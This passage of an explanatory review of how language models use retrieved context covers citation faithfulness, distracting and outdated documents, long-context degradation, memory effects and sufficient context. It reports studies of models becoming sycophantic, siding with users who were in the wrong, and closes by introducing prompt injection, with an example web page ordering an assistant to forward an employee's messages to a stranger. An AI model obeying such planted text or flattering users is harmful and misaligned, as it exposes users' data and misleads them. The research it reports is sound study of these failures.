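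hold = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | whole context)

The reward is the sum of the two. The terms for the whole context cancel, which leaves:

reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.8 with the whole context, 0.2 without the cited sentences and 0.7 with only those sentences. The drop is about 1.39, the hold is about −0.13, and the reward is about 1.25.

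Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a model that already cites numbered sentences. For each statement it wrote, they generated ten possible sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. The improved sets tended to be longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citations until the lengths matched. Without this step, citation precision on one set of questions was 62.9% instead of 82.3%.

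The average citation F1 score across five sets of tasks rose from 73.8 to 77.5 when the researchers only selected among citations, to 77.9 with training alone, and to 79.1 with both. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements, while the reward was for influence. The result therefore shows that rewarding influence can improve support, but it doesn't show how much less the model post-rationalizes.

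The reward has the same weaknesses as other removal tests. A correct citation gets almost no reward if the model could state the fact without the source. Citing only one of two sentences that contain the same fact also gets little reward, so citing both would score higher.

SelfCite also suggests that a citation chosen after the answer can be faithful. When it selects among ten sets of citations, the statement is already fixed, yet the selected sentences may well be the ones that produced it. Wallat and colleagues describe citations from a separate search after the answer as unfaithful by design, but when a citation was chosen matters less than whether the passage affected the statement.

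### Which property matters

If a reader checking a statement finds good evidence for it in the cited passage, they can rely on that evidence however the model arrived at its answer. Worledge and colleagues list question answering and fact-checking as uses for corroborative attribution. The source still has to be trustworthy, since a false page can support a false statement.

Someone trying to fix a system needs to know which sources influenced its answer. If an assistant gives the wrong amount of leave, its developer has to find the document that caused the error, and a document that agrees with the answer may not have influenced it. Some people need both kinds of attribution. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a lawyer uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer wants to know whether the draft borrows from contracts written for another state, which is a question about influence,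 and whether it complies with local law, which is a question about support.

Wallat and colleagues argue that readers in fields such as law and medicine need faithful citations too, because the documents are complex and a reader may not be able to tell whether a passage supports a claim. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can rely on a passage and still misread it. Better evidence that the passage supports the claim would help such a reader more than proof that the model used the passage.

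Whether a source influenced an answer matters more to readers when the source changes. Suppose an AI medical assistant recalls a drug dose from its training and cites a guideline that happens to agree. The guideline supports the dose until it is revised. The assistant may then keep giving the old dose and cite the new guideline for it. Earlier checks that the guideline supported the dose would not have revealed this risk.

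## Relevant context, and context that sways an answer without bearing on it

A document can be genuine, on topic and influential and still make an answer worse. If the leave assistant relies on the old policy, it tells the employee she gets 12 weeks when she is entitled to 16.

### On topic, useful, influential

A segment is relevant if it bears on the question asked, and its topic is only a rough guide to that. The old parental leave policy has no bearing on what the employee gets today, though it would if she asked how the rules had changed. Her personnel record is relevant even if it never mentions leave, because it contains the start date that determines whether she qualifies.

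Usefulness is how much a segment helps the model reach a correct answer. A relevant passage can be useless if the model would answer correctly without it or interprets it incorrectly. Influence can make an answer better or worse, so a high influence score doesn't show that a passage was relevant.

In their study of hidden states, Yeh and Li called a document relevant if it contained the correct answer or information that directly supported it. A distracting document resembled the question but had no such information, and a random document neither resembled the question nor had such information. By these definitions, the old policy is distracting. Yeh and Li had GPT-5 sort the documents and gave it the correct answer. An assistant in use has no correct answer to compare documents with, so sorting them is harder.

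*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) deals with cases like the old policy. It measures how often an outdated document overturns an answer that the model gets right with no document, and it compares outdated documents with matching current ones. One test keeps the documents fixed and changes only the date the model must answer for. A model that uses documents properly should rely on the same document for one date and not for another. Using the documents' dates in the search consistently reduced the errors, provided the dates were reliable.

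### How software scores relevance

Most search software for RAG compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a question and a passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's, each a list of numbers. The top line multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

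This measures similarity of meaning, so the old leave policy can score about as well as the current one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites VersionRAG, an earlier system that tracks document versions and answered 90% of a set of version questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

A relevant passage can also have a low similarity score. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) quotes a test question asking which character has been to Helsinki. The answer is in a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The museum is in Helsinki, but the sentence doesn't mention the city. A sentence about someone else's plans to visit Helsinki could easily score higher.

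Raising the similarity score a passage needs doesn't solve this. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested giving models only the memories whose similarity to the user's question exceeded a threshold. With no threshold, irrelevant memories spoiled the answer in 50% of the test cases designed to provoke this, and models failed in 20% of the cases where they needed a memory. With a threshold of 0.6, the first rate fell to 0%, but the second rose to 97%.

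Another option is to have a second model judge which passages are relevant. It can read dates and work out that a start date matters. In the same study, using a model to select the memories cut the first kind of failure from 50% to 31% and raised the second only from 19% to 27%. The selection made almost no difference to how often the answering model deferred to the user's stored beliefs. The second model can use only the information it is given, so it has no good way to choose between the two leave policies if neither has a date.

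Developers can also score a passage by whether removing it makes the answer better or worse. This method resembles leave-one-out but compares correctness instead of probability, so it needs questions with known answers. It comes closest to measuring usefulness, but removing a passage can improve an answer simply by shortening the context. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) found that filtering out distracting passages helped mainly because it shortened the context.

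### Distracting passages

Gao and colleagues gave three open models contexts of up to 128,000 tokens in which one passage contained the answer to a question. The rest was filler, either unrelated text or distractors, which were Wikipedia passages that matched the question but, according to a model that checked them, did not contain the answer. They raised the share of distractors in the filler from zero to 100% while keeping the total length fixed.

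In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of distractors accounted for 58% of the total loss in accuracy. If every distractor had done equal harm, they would have accounted for 10%.

The researchers explain this through attention weights, which have to add up to 1. Leaving out a small term for the question and instructions, the share of attention that goes to the passage with the answer is:

share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)

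Here p is the proportion of distractors in the filler. The filler draws a times as much attention as the answer passage if all of it is unrelated, and b times as much if all of it is distracting. Suppose a is 1 and b is 50. The answer passage gets 50% of the attention when the filler has no distractors, about 14% when 10% of the filler is distractors, and about 2% when all of it is. Replacing half of the distractors in that last case with unrelated text raises the answer passage's share only to about 4%.

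Attention weights are an imperfect guide to influence, but the models' accuracy followed the same general curve. This is a problem for scoring passages by answer quality, because removing any one of fifty distractors changes very little and so makes each look harmless.

Distracting text also causes a different kind of error from random text. Yeh and Li tested Gemma3-27B on trivia questions it could answer unaided. With random documents, it often declined to answer but was wrong only 0.7% of the time. With distracting documents, it was wrong 29.7% of the time and declined 61.8% of the time.

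Chroma wrote its own distractors for a question about the best writing advice the writer got from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice, another gave advice from a high school classmate, and a third gave advice the writer no longer believed in, so it was outdated, like the old leave policy. A single distractor lowered accuracy across the 18 models, and four lowered it further. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

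Newer models seem to cope better with distractors. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested three Claude models on finding one exchange among many similar ones in a long conversation. Cutting the conversation to a quarter of its length without regard to content kept the needed exchange in only 26% of cases, and Opus's score fell by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same amount was cut but that exchange was kept, Opus lost 0.060 and Sonnet 0.112. So removing most of the distractors did not help the two larger models. Sonnet's slight drop may be because some of the text labelled as distracting was useful. The smallest model, Haiku, gained 0.198, but that test had only 50 examples.

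### Position in the context window

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered best when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it came in the middle, an effect now known as "lost in the middle". *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) lists GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, both now several generations old, among the models Liu's team tested.

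Chroma gave models the easy task of finding one sentence in a text, and found no notable difference in accuracy across 11 positions of the sentence. In another Chroma task, models had to copy out thousands of repetitions of a word with one odd word among them. They put the odd word in the right place more often when it came near the start. So position can still matter, depending on the task.

### Length alone

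A longer context usually contains more distractors, so a drop in accuracy could come from the length or the distractors. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the information and the question to check that it could find them.

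When filler extended the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy the information it needed exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Failure to find the information therefore does not explain the drop. Accuracy still fell when researchers replaced the filler with blank spaces. Even when they blocked the model from attending to the filler at all, its accuracy at adding three numbers from a list dropped from 97% to 47%.

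Blocking the filler still leaves a large gap between the information and the question. To test whether this gap alone explained the drop in accuracy, Du and colleagues moved the information next to the question and put the blank spaces before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

The commercial models tested held up better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. The Claude results are hard to use because the paper prints identical figures for two different tasks. Copying out the relevant information first helps models that struggle. When Mistral-7B did this and then solved the problem from the copy alone, its accuracy on long maths problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

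Tests on later models show large differences between them. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, but one model lost nothing. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested 26 models, with inputs of up to a million tokens. The models' overall scores were an average of 24.3% lower when the longest inputs were included than when inputs were limited to 128,000 tokens. The loss was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7.

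The losses also depended on the kind of task. GPT-5.2's score for learning from examples in the context stayed near 98, while its score for finding particular passages fell from 88 to 47. Some of these losses came from missing text rather than length itself. When an input was too long for a model's context window, the researchers cut out the middle, which may have contained the text the model needed.

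*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested more recent models on questions about chains of citations between scientific papers, such as whether one paper connects to another. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, which could be chance, since each setting had at most 100 questions. Filling the context with computer code, essays, novels or Wikipedia passages made no clear difference either. Chain length did make a difference, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring at least 83% on chains of up to 16 papers but 59% on chains of 32.

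The shortest inputs tested were 200,000 tokens long, so these results can't rule out a drop in performance between short contexts and long ones. They do suggest that recent models can handle very long inputs without getting steadily worse as the inputs get longer, and that the reasoning a question requires can matter more than the amount of text around it.

Tran and Saparov added a wrong option, "None of these targets is reachable from the source," to multiple-choice questions that each already had a correct option. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14% because it chose the new option for 85 of the 100 questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

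### Memories that change unrelated answers

Context dependence means that a model's answer changes with the surrounding context, including context that should make no difference. Information about the user is a common cause, since products may add the same memories to conversations on any subject.

PersistBench has 500 test cases, each with a question and a set of made-up memories about the user. In 200 cases, the memories and the question concern different parts of the user's life. If such memories distort the answer, Pulipaka and colleagues call it "cross-domain leakage", though nobody else receives the information. Another 200 test for sycophancy, or agreeing with the user against the evidence. In the last 100, the model needs a memory to answer well. The table gives failure rates in percent.

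| Model | Irrelevant memory distorted the answer | Deferred to the user's beliefs or traits | Missed a needed memory, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Median of 18 models | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

The last column suggests that GPT-4o's rate in the first column was low partly because it ignored memories in general. Claude Opus 4.5 used memories well when it needed them and still mostly left out irrelevant ones, but no model avoided sycophancy.

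These rates are much higher than a typical user would experience. The researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail. For the first two columns, they also generated three responses per case and counted a failure if any was bad. If each response fails with probability f, the chance of at least one failure in three is 1 − (1 − f)³. A 53% rate therefore corresponds to a single-response failure rate between 22%, if all cases are equally hard, and 53%, if a model always fails on some cases and never on others.

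As a control, the researchers swapped memories at random between cases. The first kind of failure became 2 to 12 times less common, which helps to show that the memories were responsible. The harm came mostly from particular pairings of memory and question, such as a memory that shared a phrase with the question. In some cases the model also applied the user's traits to another person the user had asked about.

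*Beyond Similarity* (2026) compared AI agents with and without memory. The agents gave sycophantic answers in 19.3% of tests without memory and in roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. Memories also changed the details that agents filled in when they called a tool. A user might notice an odd remark in a reply but miss a wrong setting in a tool call.

### Real conversations and sycophancy

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real chat histories from 38 students who had taken their ordinary questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending in a question like "Was I wrong?" All ten came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

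The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, which summarizes the student based on those conversations. The last two columns give the change from the first in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no history (%) | With full conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
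| GPT-5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |

The memory profiles contained less information than the conversations but usually had a larger effect. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, which some models may have treated as a request to be agreeable. The experiment didn't test the profile and the instruction separately.

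The students' gender and political views seemed to matter less. Neither had a significant effect on how often the models sided with them, although 38 people are too few to detect a small effect. Earlier work that Jain and colleagues cite found that models were less agreeable when the person asking for advice was male, but there the gender was part of the account itself. In this study it could appear only in the history.

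### When an answer should depend on the user

The leave assistant's answer should depend on the employee's start date, because of the one-year condition, but not on a memory that she was in a bad mood last week. Her mood might be a reason to phrase the reply more gently, but it doesn't change the number of weeks of leave.

A simple test of whether a fact is relevant is whether changing it would change the correct answer. The result depends on the question as well as the remembered fact. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes Sichuan food. That preference is irrelevant to a question about the weather, and it may or may not matter when the user orders dinner. But if the user is vegetarian, every food order should reflect that.

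Even a relevant memory can be overused. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether assistants keep recommending things that fit one preference after the user has had enough of them. A standing instruction can also remain in force after it stops being useful. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to find only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field later came out in other forms, and the tool left it out for months. Nothing looked wrong because Illingworth didn't know to expect the missing material.

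One objection is that no context is neutral, so there is no unbiased answer for a memory to distort. Jain and colleagues' results partly support this. With no history at all, the models sided with a user who was in the wrong between 30% and 73% of the time. Adding unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user raised the rate by 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. We therefore can't assume that the answer a model gives with an empty context is the right one.

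But we can judge whether an answer depends on the context without having a neutral context. If the assistant tells a cheerful employee that she gets 16 weeks of leave and an anxious one that she gets 12, at least one answer is wrong, whichever mood counts as normal, and the company's policy determines which. The objection is stronger for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether an employee should take all her leave at once. An anxious employee's worries may be a good reason to give her different advice, and reasonable people could disagree about how much those worries should count.

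### Regenerating without personalization

Gemini users can run a removal test themselves. According to Google's help page, as of March 2026, they can select "Try without personalization" to regenerate a personalised response. If the new answer is different, the personal information may be the reason.

The test removes all the personal information at once, so it can't show whether an email, a photo or a past chat changed the answer. Users can try to narrow this down by disconnecting one app at a time, but information from a disconnected app may remain in past chats. Google also offers a switch that turns personalisation off for a whole chat. Turning it off partway through leaves the earlier messages in the context, including any personal details they contain. A cleaner test is to start a new chat and turn personalisation off before asking the question.

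A single rerun is weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Take the driver who asked Gemini about tyres. Suppose it recommends all-weather tyres 70% of the time, whether or not it has access to his photos. The chance that two answers differ is then:

(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42

So he would see a change 42% of the time and might wrongly blame his photos. A rerun can also miss a real effect. If the photos raised the chance of that recommendation from 50% to 80%, the two answers would still agree half the time.

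Jain and colleagues' study has a gap of this kind. The students also rated pairs of political explanations, one written with their history and one without, for how closely each reflected their views. The two ratings differed in 48% of pairs, but the study has no ratings for pairs in which both explanations were written without the history, so there is no way to tell how many of those differences were due to chance.

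Repeating the test helps rule out chance. If Gemini recommends all-weather tyres in nine of ten answers with personalisation and three of ten without, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Seven of ten against five of ten would be very weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. The driver should ask the identically worded question in a new chat each time, so that earlier answers don't become part of the context.

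## When the context is enough to answer

If the developer removed everything irrelevant from the leave assistant's context, the assistant would have every rule it needs but would still lack the employee's start date. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) proposes a definition that separates contexts like this one from those that contain enough information to answer the question.

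### The definition

Whether a context is sufficient depends on the question. Formally, a context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, but it doesn't have to be correct. Correctness was deliberately left out because software that checks sufficiency while an assistant is in use has no list of correct answers.

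Joren and colleagues also describe sufficient context less formally, as containing everything necessary for a definitive answer. The two versions can disagree. "16 weeks" is a plausible answer to the employee's question, but it isn't definitive without her start date. Their examples favour the stricter reading:

- **Several steps.** "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A model may combine facts, but it may not assume a connection that the context doesn't give.
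- **Ambiguous questions.** Someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This is sufficient, because it answers the question whichever Mia the person meant.
- **Ambiguous contexts.** "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It does if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

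By the same reasoning, the assistant can't assume that the employee has completed a year. Her context would be sufficient for a different question, such as what the current policy grants.

### Relevance, correctness and confidence

A passage can be highly relevant and still insufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room that the "404" web error is supposedly named after. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and what causes it is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

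A sufficient context can also be wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a false one, for example by swapping one singer's name for another. Setiawan instructed three small models to use only the context and to decline if it didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one passage contained the false answer. Setiawan counts every answer given with an altered passage as a failure. But the altered passage meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, so a model that repeated the false answer was following its instructions.

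A model's confidence is also different from whether the context is sufficient. A model can be confident and right about a fact it learned in training, even if the context doesn't mention it. It can also be confident that the employee gets 16 weeks because the policy states the figure clearly. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested four methods that judge the evidence by reading the model's finished answer. The questions were about invented news, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The methods ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

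### Automatic raters

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each context was enough to answer the question. They prompted the model to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, then to answer them and give a yes-or-no verdict. With one worked example in the prompt, its verdicts matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. Checking whether the correct answer appears in the context matched the human labels 81% of the time, and that method requires knowing the answer.

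The rater rated the context insufficient for many standard test questions. The share was 55.4% for MuSiQue and about 56% for HotpotQA, two collections with many questions that require combining facts, and 22.6% for FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages. The MuSiQue figure is surprising because the researchers used the questions meant to be answerable from the supplied passages. The rater may have missed some chains of facts.

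### Answering anyway

The table shows what five models did with the human-labelled questions whose context was insufficient, in percent.

| Model | Wrong | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6 | 55.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2 | 73.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 61.5 | 23.1 |

When the context was insufficient, every model here declined to answer at least half the time. Joren and colleagues conclude that models in this situation tend to answer wrongly more often than they decline, which may be true of the larger collections, especially for questions with several steps. With sufficient context, the same models still answered wrongly between 3.2% and 25.4% of the time.

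On the three large collections, the best models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases where the rater had judged the context insufficient. In some of these cases, the model had learned the answer in training. In others, it combined a step from the context with one learned in training, it guessed the answer to a yes-or-no question, or the rater had made a mistake. The rate was only 8% to 23% on the human-labelled questions, probably because they were chosen to be difficult.

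### Deciding when to answer

An assistant that declined whenever the rater found the context insufficient would lose all of those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine the rater's label with the model's confidence, using a standard statistical method called logistic regression:

chance that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × label))

The label is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient. Software fits a, b and c using questions with known answers. The developer picks a threshold, and the assistant answers only if the result is above it. Suppose a is −2, b is 3, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. With a confidence of 0.6, the result is 0.69 if the context is sufficient and 0.45 if it isn't, so the assistant answers only with sufficient context. With a confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.67 even if the context is insufficient, so the assistant answers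 either way.

For commercial models, the researchers measured confidence by asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct. They then compared the combined method with confidence alone, based on accuracy among the questions the model answered under each method. Adding the label raised accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

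These labels came from a smaller, cheaper rater, which read the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled it sufficient if any single chunk was sufficient. This method would wrongly label the context insufficient if the leave policy were in one chunk and the employee's start date in another.

### Newer models

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 more recent models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. The answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions depended on something the wiki documented only later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor wasn't a recognised item and would provide 0 points,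 but the correct figure is 4.

The researchers count only the first kind of reply as a correct abstention, because a model's old information can't establish that an item doesn't exist. The table gives the percentage of correct abstentions on the 300 questions, with extended reasoning switched off for the Gemma and Qwen models.

| Model | No search | One search | Could search again |
|---|---|---|---|
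| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3 | 36.0 | 19.7 |
| Average of all 40 set-ups | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |

Searching made models much more likely to admit that they lacked the answer, whereas Joren and colleagues had found that models declined to answer less often when they had retrieved passages. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that Gemma's rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only the questions with insufficient context, and those may be harder. The kind of gap may matter too, since a list of four armor materials makes it fairly obvious that copper is missing.

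In the last column, the models judged for themselves whether they had enough information and could request up to two more searches. This made them less likely to abstain correctly and raised their accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The additional text may partly explain the drop in correct abstentions, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced them.

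Neither newer nor larger models did reliably better, but the test didn't include any Claude models or the largest ones from OpenAI and Google. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, less directly, using multiple-choice medical questions. The model got 94.6% of the answerable questions right, but it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was the correct option. Nobody had told it that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier work, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to about 50%, so GPT-6 Sol's low rate may be due as much to the instructions as to the model.

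Some models notice that information is missing and answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to decline questions that lacked a necessary fact. Afterwards it recognised the gap in its written reasoning 77.8% of the time but declined only 63.6%. They then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. These models almost always declined once they had noticed a gap.

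### Naming what is missing

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't tell a system what to look for next. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, present a system that describes the gap and searches for the missing fact:

1. A small model, the judge, reads the question and the evidence collected so far and decides whether the evidence is sufficient.
2. If it isn't, the judge fills in four fields: the type of gap, the person or thing concerned, the fact needed and a short description.
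3. Software adds the second and third fields to the original question and searches for six documents.
4. A larger model selects useful sentences, and software copies them word for word into the evidence.
5. The process repeats until the judge is satisfied or the system has searched four times. The larger model then answers.

For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", the first search might establish that Chris Columbus directed the film. The judge would then enter "Chris Columbus" and "country of birth", and the next search would include both.

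With the same answering model and search method, S2G-RAG gave exactly the right answer to 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 32.7% for SIM-RAG, an earlier system that checks a draft answer to decide whether to keep searching. On TriviaQA, where one document is often enough, S2G-RAG scored 72.0% and SIM-RAG scored 70.7%. Removing the judge cut S2G-RAG's HotpotQA score to 27.5%. The separate fields mattered much less, since the system still scored 41.5% when the judge described the missing information in ordinary prose.

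The judge erred on the side of caution, wrongly rating the evidence sufficient in 6.44% of cases and insufficient in 31.60%. These error rates are uncertain because the answer key treated the evidence as sufficient whenever the system had found all the right documents, but the judge was given only the selected sentences. If the selection left out a vital sentence, a rating of "insufficient" was correct but still counted as an error.

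S2G-RAG also answers when it runs out of searches, even if the judge still rates the evidence insufficient. *MARA* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for questions about charts, slides and other documents. The system grades the evidence as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and declines to answer only if it has found nothing useful. Neither approach would suit the leave assistant, because no search of the company's policies will find the employee's start date.

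### Whether the answer reaches the model

Even when a search finds the right document, the model may not receive the answer, because software may shorten the documents to save space. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, measured this with a check called answer-in-context, which is 1 if the correct answer appears in the text that reaches the model and 0 if it doesn't. The experiments allowed 160 tokens of evidence per question. On HotpotQA, a small Qwen model had an average F1 score (the overlap in words between its answer and the correct one) of 0.596 when the answer was in that text and 0.123 when it wasn't. Answer-in-context predicted the score better than whether the search had found the right documents.

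An obvious objection is that this is nearly circular, since a model should do better when the answer is in front of it. Bala responds by looking only at questions for which the search had found every necessary document. In 27% of these, the answer no longer appeared after the software had cut the text down. F1 for those questions was 0.20, compared with 0.61 for the rest. This shows that answer-in-context isn't just another measure of search quality, but it doesn't fully answer the objection.

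Experiments that changed how the software selected text are better evidence. On one collection, a method that kept material from more of the necessary documents, but didn't keep the answer more often, did not improve F1. On HotpotQA, a compression program preserved the answer 24 percentage points less often than the best selection method, and its F1 was 0.125 lower. So the measure predicts which changes will help, which a purely circular measure wouldn't. The most useful finding for a developer is probably the 27%, because it locates a fault that wouldn't show up in a search log.

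Answer-in-context doesn't measure sufficiency. The employee's context contains the words "16 weeks", so it would score 1 even though her start date is missing. Calculating the score also requires the correct answer, so developers can use the metric in testing but not while an assistant is answering real questions.

### Conflicting, outdated and open-ended cases

Suppose the context contains the employee's start date and both leave policies, but the policies are undated. This seems sufficient under the formal definition, since 12 and 16 weeks are both plausible answers. But Joren and colleagues also say that contradictory information makes a context insufficient, and their Paris example suggests that something in the context has to settle which answer applies. Gu and colleagues are stricter and require the context to determine exactly one valid answer. The two leave policies and the example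 of the two Mias both fail that test.

Under the stricter rule, anyone could make a good context insufficient by adding a web page that contradicts it. To avoid this, the system has to decide which sources to disregard, and that is a judgment about trust rather than missing information. When it can't decide, the assistant can give both figures and explain that the documents disagree.

An outdated document can be complete. If the context contains only the old policy and the employee's start date, it is sufficient for the answer "12 weeks", which is wrong. Joren and colleagues give their rater the date of the question, but this helps only if the document also shows how old it is. Rashtchian and Juan mention a question about how many food allergens US labels must list. The answer became nine when sesame was added in 2023, but an older page listing eight would look just as complete.

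Other questions have no agreed standard for how much context is enough. Joren and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca, which has no set number of reviews that would be enough. If the employee asks whether to take all her leave at once, almost any context makes some answer plausible, so almost any context would count as sufficient under the formal definition. How much information is enough depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. A clinic could require its assistant to have a patient's weight, allergies and current medicines before suggesting a dose. Software could then check for each item, but the clinic would still have to decide which items to require.

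### What a label could tell the user

A "sufficient context" label means only that a rater judged that the supplied text contained enough information to answer the question. The text could still be false or out of date, and the model could have misread or ignored it. If an assistant displayed this label beside an answer, many users would probably take it to mean that the answer was right.

A "sufficient" label is also less reliable when fewer contexts really are sufficient. Joren and colleagues' figures imply that their best rater recognised 93.5% of sufficient contexts and wrongly labelled about 7.5% of insufficient ones as sufficient. If only 100 of 1,000 contexts were sufficient, the rater would label about 94 of those and 68 of the other 900 as sufficient, so only 58% of its "sufficient" labels would be correct.

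The user can check and act on a response more easily if it states what is missing. The leave assistant could tell the user that the current policy grants 16 weeks after one year's service, and that her start date isn't in its context. She knows her start date, so she can work out the answer herself.

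## When text in the context should not be believed or obeyed

The web page in the leave assistant's context might give a false start date for the employee. The page also contains instructions addressed to the assistant. An instruction can't be true or false, so the assistant has to decide instead whether its author has any right to give it orders.

### Truth and authority

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM, explain that the context included a joke from Reddit. The model treated the joke as true. Nobody had attacked the system, and the joke contained no instructions for the model.

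Prompt injection is text from a source with no right to direct the model, worded so that the model will treat it as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain an order to forward the employee's messages to a stranger, even if every factual statement on the page is true.

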